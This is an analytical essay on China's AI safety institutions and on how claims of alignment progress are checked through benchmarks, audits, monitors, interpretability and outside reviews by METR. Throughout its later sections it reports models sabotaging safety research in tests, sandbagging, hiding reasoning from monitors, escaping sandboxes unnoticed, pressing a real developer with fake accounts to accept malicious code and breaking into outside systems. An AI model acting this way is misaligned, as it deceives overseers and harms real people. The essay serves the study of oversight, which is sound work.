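In 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin as a Chinese design. The government was eager for a domestic chip, a panel of experts praised this one, and Chen received large state grants to develop successors. In January 2006 an anonymous accuser wrote on a university internet forum that Chen had taken a Motorola chip and had its markings replaced. In May official investigators concluded that he had committed fraud, and the university dismissed him.

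Few research products are easier to check than a chip, because an engineer can test it on a bench or examine it under a microscope. The Hanxin fraud still lasted three years because Chen controlled the demonstration and his backers wanted the chip to succeed. Beria, who distrusted scientists, would probably have been harder to fool. The man who exposed Chen had to do it anonymously online, outside all official channels.

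### The reforms and China's scientific strength

In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to judge researchers by a few representative works. In 2021 the patent office told local governments to end subsidies for patent applications by June and phase out the remaining patent subsidies by 2025. After the mass retractions of 2023, the education ministry ordered universities to review their retracted papers.

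These orders removed the crudest incentives, but they could not give promotion committees the ability to recognise good work. A committee that cannot recognise it still has reason to look at the name of the journal. The reforms also continued a change already under way at top universities. Zhejiang University, for example, had stopped paying for *PLOS One* papers by 2015.

None of this prevented China from becoming a scientific power. Project 523 had found artemisinin under far worse conditions. Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026) reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, though some of them work abroad. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. This figure is harder to dismiss, because a paper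 mill that can flood a minor journal would struggle to get into that list.

### Does political control hold research back?

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) is the largest statistical study of this question, covering 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. It measures academic freedom using yearly country ratings from more than 2,000 experts. The analysis controls for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, so the estimates rely on changes in academic freedom within countries. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly a third of the scale from no freedom to full freedom, was associated with 41% more patent applications two years later and 29% more citations to the country's patents after five years. These figures fell to about 32% and 21% when the analysis also included income, population and migration, for which there were fewer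 data.

A country might also grant more freedom because its research is going well. To account for this, Audretsch and colleagues used each country's past freedom, or its past level of democracy, to predict its present academic freedom, and estimated increases in patent applications of 37% to 61%. The democracy version works only if democracy affects innovation solely through academic freedom, and they acknowledge that some evidence contradicts this.

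China fits the pattern badly. Its rating fell by 0.12 in a decade, to below 0.25 out of 1 in 2021, while its patent applications boomed. But subsidies inflated the number of applications, so patents are an especially poor measure of Chinese innovation.

Studies of democracy's effect on innovation are less consistent. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) compared countries that became more democratic with countries that did not, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, and found no direct positive effect on the number, citations or originality of patents. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) used a different method on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that democracy helped. An analysis on an LSE blog found that autocracies innovate less on average but that China does considerably better than its political system would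 predict. A weak effect of democracy is compatible with a strong effect of academic freedom, because dictatorships and elected governments alike can either interfere with scientists or leave them alone.

A ruler's demand can also speed up research. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. Their data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. Two years after its first police contract in an area with above-average unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company was also about three times as likely to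 start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues caution that these products were mostly small advances and that repression is not the main source of Chinese AI innovation. The case is still good evidence that an autocrat can order useful technology. But a ministry cannot check whether an AI system is honest as easily as the police could check whether a camera recognised a face. The studies also count patents, citations and software, which do not measure how quickly a country's researchers discover that an official claim is false.

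### Who orders AI safety work

Many of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for the industry. Loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight, has been part of official policy since September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a framework, issued that month under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, which said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

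TC260, a national committee, turns such statements into technical standards. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs its AI safety group, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and another from CAICT, a state think tank that tests AI models. Zhou's laboratory both builds and evaluates large models. People who train models know where to look for faults, but Zhou's appointment also puts a developer in charge of the group that writes the standards.

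The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, does no testing itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Several members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA has its address at Tsinghua University, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Some of its experts have long warned about catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a voice in international discussions.

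### Who does the research and who pays

Universities do most of China's published AI safety research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports Concordia's finding that 20 of the 28 main research groups are at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most advanced models) in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025.

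The count depends on what Concordia includes. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains the method of an earlier edition. Its staff collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that had a substantial Chinese contribution and were about large models or AI for scientific research. They sorted the papers by topic, such as alignment or resistance to attacks. To find the main groups, they looked at the last two or three names on each paper, who are usually the people directing the work, and listed any group in which one such person had at least three papers.

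Two months are weak evidence of a trend. If papers appeared at random, two monthly counts of this size would typically differ by about ten, so a rise of 21 is probably real, but conference deadlines make some months busier than others. The longer record is more convincing, since Concordia counted an average of only about 15 papers a month in the six months before May 2024. Concordia's count is a better guide than the counts universities once paid researchers for, because no one is paid according to it, though it still measures how much researchers publish rather than how much they have learned.

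Outside critics are scarce in China because safety researchers have little money outside the established institutions and less independence at universities. EconoTimes quotes one writer's judgement that those outside the institutions have "basically no money", though no official figure exists to test this. A foreign charity that wants to help must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account receives the money. Universities offer more security, but Audretsch and colleagues note that a regulation has required a Party-appointed leader in every university department since 2013.

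Companies could pay for more safety research themselves. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most leading Chinese developers treat safety as a matter of following the rules. Several people at these companies told them that American limits on chip exports leave too little computing power for safety tests. This may be partly true, but a company that wants more chips has an obvious reason to say it.

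### What CAICT found

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, works closely with MIIT and an industry alliance. It has updated its safety tests more regularly than other Chinese testers. In July 2025 it published ratings of how safely 15 models write code. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT placed them in four classes.

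| Rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, has reported unfavorable results for Chinese models. AI Safety in China describes its tests of coding models, which found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Eleven of the 15 models from three prominent national companies were rated medium or high risk. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* covers another set of CAICT tests, in which all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time.

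But CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. It reported, for example, that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to provoke it. That means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, and outsiders cannot run the model to find out because they don't know which one it is.

A finding about a named model is much easier to check than one about an anonymous model. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. Since they published the question and DeepSeek had released the model, anyone with enough computing power could try it. CAICT itself named R1 in one report on a joint test with Ant Group. In the test, 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories.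 Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek. This may be a coincidence, but competitors generally have less reason to keep each other anonymous when they report faults.

### What anonymity does

Suppose a software company must choose one of 15 models, knowing that two are high risk. The published ratings don't help it do better than choosing at random, which gives it a 13% chance of picking one of the two. It is in much the same position as the operators at Chernobyl, who used a reactor with faults that other people knew about. Developers lose no customers for having a high-risk model and gain none for having the safest. A foreign laboratory that suspects the tests were too lenient cannot compare its own result for a model with the official one.

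Anonymity may still well give the ministry a more accurate picture of Chinese models than naming them would. Companies take part in CAICT's tests voluntarily, and fewer would do so if a bad result made headlines. In Levitt and Snyder's model, too, an employer who wants early warnings has to reduce the penalty for bad news. But anonymity also means that only the ministry and the companies can act on what they learn, and both also want the industry to grow.

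CAICT changed the arrangement somewhat in 2026. It invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The certificates give companies a good reason to take part, but they also reward companies for reaching a particular score, and a company that expects a model to fail need not register it.

### The benchmark of July 2026

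On 13 July 2026, a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a new national AI safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet the country's needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks and to score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed each model large numbers of unusual inputs, and people will supervise the tests.

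The centre needs the companies' help because they know their models best. But companies that help write a benchmark also learn what is in it, and they may leave out dangers they have overlooked in their own products. Even if every company acted in good faith, a benchmark that missed the same dangers as the developers would be a weak check on them, like a test that shares the superior's errors in the yes-men model.

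"Content safety" creates a different difficulty, because Chinese standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's approved narratives as a security risk, according to research cited in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what happened in China on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. The model avoided answering, which would count as safe behaviour under those standards. A month later, The Straits Times reports, Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or closed test environment, in which the British AI Security Institute was examining it. American models have also escaped from their tests. If a benchmark combined the two kinds of safety in one score, a model could score well by avoiding politically sensitive answers even if it were unreliable in other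 respects.

### Evidence of openness

The British test is also evidence against treating Chinese AI safety as a closed command programme. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so others can download and run the models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that regards these models as a security threat, counts at least seven capable Chinese developers that do this. Foreign researchers can therefore examine these models without government permission, which was not possible with Soviet reactors.

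However, outsiders have to do most of this work themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the time of release. The companies may have run other tests privately. Many of the releases were probably minor versions, so the figure exaggerates how little is known about the important models.

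Chinese safety researchers post much of their work as preprints, and some of it deals with the most alarming risks. One group has measured how readily AI agents copy themselves, AI Safety in China reports. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety to write joint assessments. A Concordia staff member contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and in October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*).

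Concordia AI also runs its own tests and publishes unwelcome results, even though it holds forums at the government's annual AI conference and so has a relationship to protect. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

Yu calls the Chinese approach to AI "managed pluralism", in which the state sets the conditions under which companies compete. Safety work fits this description too. Ministries dictate the standards and official tests, while university researchers mostly choose their own problems and share their results with foreigners. Polanyi would have recognised the researchers' work as science, but he would have worried about how long the ministries would tolerate their independence.

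### Questions that few people ask

Official statements about loss of control have not yet produced much research inside companies. Graylin and colleagues found that the subject was largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities and that developers paid little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's colleagues, is more hopeful and thinks China's specialist safety institutions have begun to take such risks seriously. The state think tank whose coding tests were described in *AI Safety in China* ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near future. That forecast is defensible, but it is also convenient for a ministry that wants the industry to grow, and no outside body has the job of challenging it.

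The rules leave companies much room to follow their own priorities. ChinAI cites Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, as saying that regulation of the most advanced models doesn't require regular attempts to make them misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. Chinese standards allow but do not require a developer to hire an outside assessor. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the country's most capable tester, has no known legal power to demand a competitor's model before release.

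Research on what goes on inside large models was also scarce in Concordia's 2024 survey. This is partly because many such studies use small models, which Concordia left out.

Political limits probably explain other gaps better. Xi's demand for human control does not specify which humans should have it, and Beraja and colleagues found that police use of AI makes unrest less likely. A benchmark from a government ministry is unlikely to include misuse by the police among its 31 risks.

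Training a model to censor a subject it knows about teaches it to withhold information from its user, and it would be useful to know whether this makes it more likely to withhold other things. Chinese researchers have suitable models and the skill to find out, but a paper finding that it does would be an argument against censorship that the law requires. Foreign researchers can study this for as long as Chinese companies release their models' weights. China had new export controls on AI by late October 2026, though Concordia does not expect them to end open releases.

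## How claims of alignment progress are checked today

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, already publishes a report similar to the one the leader in the opening example would receive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. An alignment institute could give its superior the same kinds of evidence: benchmark scores, rates of bad behaviour in tests, findings about a model's internal workings, and a written argument that combines them. Each of these can mislead a superior even if the researchers are honest.

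### Safety scores and general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, so it is the easiest evidence for a superior to read. Ren and colleagues examined one weakness of benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, ranked the models in much the same order as the general ability scores did.

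If the correlation between a safety score and general ability is 0.9, ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation between models, leaving 19% for everything else, including luck. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a larger model. Unlike the failures that Goodhart's law describes, this can happen even if nobody optimizes for the score. Not every safety benchmark has this problem. Some scores barely correlated with general ability, and more capable models scored as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge.

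Testers now pay more attention to what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such tests, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes them as "still nascent". Unlike tests of a model's capabilities, these tests have to establish what it will do.

Better behaviour doesn't always mean lower risk. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision. If a new model misbehaves half as often per session but runs ten times as many unsupervised sessions, incidents rise fivefold, and a leader who saw only the per-session rate would think things had improved.

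### How much a clean test proves

In one UK AISI test, the model plays a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have the problem. Tests like these can find bad behaviour and show differences between models.

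A clean result is much weaker evidence than a result that finds a failure. *Section 4a*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. If an audit of that size finds no instance of a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour could still occur in up to one session in 770, by the 3/*n* rule. A company that runs 100,000 sessions a day could have up to 130 incidents daily. Lowering that limit to one session in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean sessions, or about 130 such audits. These calculations slightly overstate the strength of the evidence, because sessions in the same scenario are not fully independent.

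The grader can also miss a failure. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for models that cheat in capability tests, and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds. A configuration mistake had made one cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. That attempt set off a security alert, but less obvious cheating might not set one off.

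The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction *a* of the test sessions and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − *a*)*n* sessions then show its ordinary behaviour, so the bound becomes 3/[(1 − *a*)*n*]. The bound doubles if the model recognises half the tests, and there is no bound if it recognises all of them.

### Models that notice the test

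Models can suspect that they are being tested in a very high share of evaluations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had already warned in February that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

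If 96% of the sessions in a 2,300-session audit gave testers no useful information, only 92 would remain, and the bound would rise from one in 770 to about one in 31. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model's reasoning can include the possibility that it is in a test without this changing its behavior. Anthropic instructs Claude to behave the same way whether or not it might be in a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic, which found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If testers could learn nothing from those sessions, the bound for an audit of 2,300 would be about one in 440. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's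 behaviour, or even in which direction.

It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. In this case, the belief that it was in a test seems to have served as an excuse for behaving worse.

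Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sensible, but testers can't be as confident that good behaviour is evidence of alignment. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement, and a leader would see the same falling attack rate either way.

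More realistic tests would help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to give models realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal a test. However, models are getting better at detecting inconsistencies, so the next model may recognize a test that this year's model did not.

### Looking inside the model and watching it work

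Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing internally, which could reveal suspicions the model never writes down. Anthropic's 43% figure came from this kind of research. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a definite choice.

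This is more informative than asking the model whether it noticed the test. But the number also depends on whether the tools read the model correctly and on how the judge distinguishes a 5 from a 6. A superior who can't follow the research can't check either of these. As with test results, finding a deceptive process through interpretability is strong evidence, but failing to find one may only mean that the tools are poor.

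Developers also use other AI systems to monitor a model's actions and written reasoning while it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it wrote down no working for a monitor to read. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes.

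In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This version of the model ran without its usual safeguards and refused to try in 64% of all sessions, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.45 × 0.36). An institute could accurately report the 64% or the 16% to reassure its leader, or the 45% to seek a larger budget.

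The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. AISI also tested a model code-named DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but did not disclose its developer. Customers therefore can't tell whose model the result describes, as with CAICT's anonymous ratings.

### Anthropic's written argument

Engineers in other fields combine this kind of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic has produced similar documents since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low but not fully negligible. The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's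 August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which it would probably have left out if it only wanted to please its readers.

The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models very probably don't have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Another is that if they did, the company's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a misalignment is 2% and that the safeguards would then fail 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.8%.

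That multiplication works only if the 40% still applies to a model that has already fooled the alignment tests. A model that can hide its aims from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors. If it always could, the safeguards would not reduce the risk below the full 2%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may be better at concealment, and more aware of tests, than the company believes. Either would weaken several of the claims at once.

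### METR's review

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

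The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outside experts in this review agreed that the risk is low mostly because they thought the models were not yet able to do enough damage. That reason will stop holding as the models improve, and no alignment institute could take credit for it. A leader told only that the experts agree the risk is low could easily conclude that the alignment research worked.

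It is also becoming harder to confirm that a model's abilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. An argument from limited ability therefore also requires evidence that the model can't do certain things.

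METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. METR (2025) reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but warned that the model could be doing a significant amount of misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because other evidence had since appeared.

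A sceptic could suspect METR of avoiding a confrontation by always accepting the final rating. The other explanation is that the risk was low and Anthropic argued for it badly. METR published embarrassing details and used evidence from outside the company, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

### What reviewers are allowed to see

The October review was, in METR's words, "relatively lightweight", because its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

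METR saw far more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but falls short of what Merton called organised scepticism.

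In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR used extensive non-public data to reach that view, so a critic with only the public report would have been in a much weaker position to raise the issue.

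Anthropic has since widened this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that it would let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic also gave them office space and company computers, and can no longer veto publication of their risk analysis.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Few people understand these models well enough to review them, so some social overlap is probably unavoidable for now. The objection about authority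 is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

Even so, preparing records for METR had exposed one of Anthropic's oversights before the wider access began. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company's own staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

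Reviewers can also compare companies, which they could not do if a single institute did all the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of them had withheld information important to its conclusions.

### Checks in published research

Most alignment research appears in papers, which other scientists are free to check, rather than in company risk reports. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie tried to measure how often anyone does check them. Four of the papers were on training models with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. He looked for five signs of good practice in each. Nine papers properly discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial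 results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

Navaie found independent verification in none of the ten alignment papers, but the sample is tiny. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. (For zero cases out of *n*, Navaie's method gives an upper limit of 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).) If one alignment paper in five had been independently verified, a sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and he had some stake in the result because he was proposing a code of practice that includes independent verification. A study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder from outside, is under way.

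Navaie's method also has a bias that a larger sample won't remove. A paper can't cite a replication published a year later, so the method would miss much of the checking that happens in an open field. Its results show that alignment researchers rarely obtain an independent check before they publish. To find out whether later studies support their claims, someone would have to follow the same papers for several years and look for attempts to replicate the results.

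An open system allows independent verification but does not ensure that it happens. Researchers gain more from a new result than from repeating someone else's, and they may lack the access needed to check results on the largest models. A leader could help by ordering and paying for replications, as long as the researchers doing them lost nothing by reporting a failure to replicate.

### Planted flaws

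Researchers can, however, create tests with known answers. They train a model to have a particular hidden flaw, then see whether a team that doesn't know what the flaw is can find it. Even a leader who understood none of the methods could use such a test. Someone outside the institute could toss a coin for each of ten models to decide whether to plant a flaw in it, then ask the institute which models were flawed. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

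In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, without access to its internal workings or training data, did not. This is good evidence that some auditing methods work and that outside reviewers need more access than an ordinary customer has.

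Other planted flaws have been harder to find. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The searching team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from ordinary ones. One method, further training on a correct example, brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, which made false alarms likely. The difficulty of detecting sandbagging matters for METR's October conclusion, because anyone who calls a model safe on the grounds that its abilities are limited must assume it isn't hiding stronger ones.

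Success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to more capable systems, because natural flaws may be harder to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the auditors' method catches 95% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the method catches natural flaws equally well and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.6%. But if it catches only half of the natural flaws in a more capable model, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 5%. The exercise measures only the catch rate for planted flaws, and nobody yet knows the rate for natural ones.

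Auditors may find flaws that arise in ordinary training less often than flaws that researchers plant as a test. Researchers usually plant a flaw through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that developed over the whole of training. A more capable model may also be better at concealment than the models auditors practised on. Anthropic seems to share some of this caution. In its August report, it concludes from experience with deliberately adversarial training only that severe unknown misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", a weaker conclusion than it draws from experience with earlier models. Researchers can repeat the exercise on each new model and make the flaws harder to find, but they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

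## Central AI projects, internal critics and AI researchers

If a government merged the leading AI companies into one project, METR could no longer compare them, and the government could decide which outsiders, if any, saw the evidence. People have still proposed such a project several times since 2024, for quite different reasons.

### Proposals for a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes this call and explains how a president might act on it without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the supply of materials and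 services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government used it to take most of the country's AI computing power, private developers would be unable to train leading models. Experts disagree about whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

The commission wanted to beat China, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to take AI away from its owners. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, and *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), published three days later, explained that he meant expropriation, not a bailout. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work by the research organisation Forethought on another idea, sharing the project between governments. A related note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft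 treaty, though its author doesn't plan to take the work further.

The American government has so far done much less than any of these proposals call for. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump said the force would coordinate federal efforts but did not say what powers it would have.

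Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Alignment has no counterpart to the Manhattan Project's desert test.

### Would one project be safer?

The usual argument for a single project is that competing companies rush development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the Western developers would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and a regulator could slow separate companies without a merger. A merger would also remove competitors' reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

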